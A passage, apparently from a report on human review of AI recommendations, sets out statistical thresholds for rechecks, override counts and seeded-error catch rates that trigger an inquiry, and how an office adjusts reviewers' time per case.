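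In a typical month they find about three missed errors among the 300 approvals. The 95% range for the true share is 0.3% to 2.9%, or roughly 30 to 280 missed errors in the whole month. After a year of similar results, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.4%.

Any of these results starts an inquiry:

- A recheck finds a severe missed error. The office immediately searches for similar cases.
- Rechecks find eight or more missed errors among the 300 approvals. If nothing has changed, this should happen in about one month in 70.
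- A reviewer overrides fewer than 18 or more than 52 of their 1,000 recommendations, when about 35 is normal. Among ten reviewers, chance alone should cause this about once every three years.
- A reviewer catches fewer than 33 of their last 50 seeds. Someone who catches 80% in the long run has less than a 1% chance of scoring this low. Each reviewer gets only five seeds a month, so it takes ten months to collect 50.

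Whoever runs the inquiry first checks whether the AI or the mix of cases has changed. Someone then reads a random sample of the reviewer's decisions without knowing which were overrides. The reviewer faces no penalty for the number that triggered the inquiry.

Next, the office checks whether the reviewer had enough time. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer that could look up only one figure per brief caught a third of the planted errors, while one that could look up all nine caught every error. People may also miss errors when they can check less, so during an inquiry the office suspends the volume target and temporarily gives the reviewer 12 minutes per case instead of six. If the reviewer then catches the errors, the time limit was probably the problem, and the office should lengthen it for everyone.

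If the office doesn't have the resources for that, it could carefully check a random sample of recommendations instead of reviewing every one, at least where it can easily undo a mistake. Ghanem predicts that sampling would catch more errors than approving every item in a hurry, but nobody has tested this directly.
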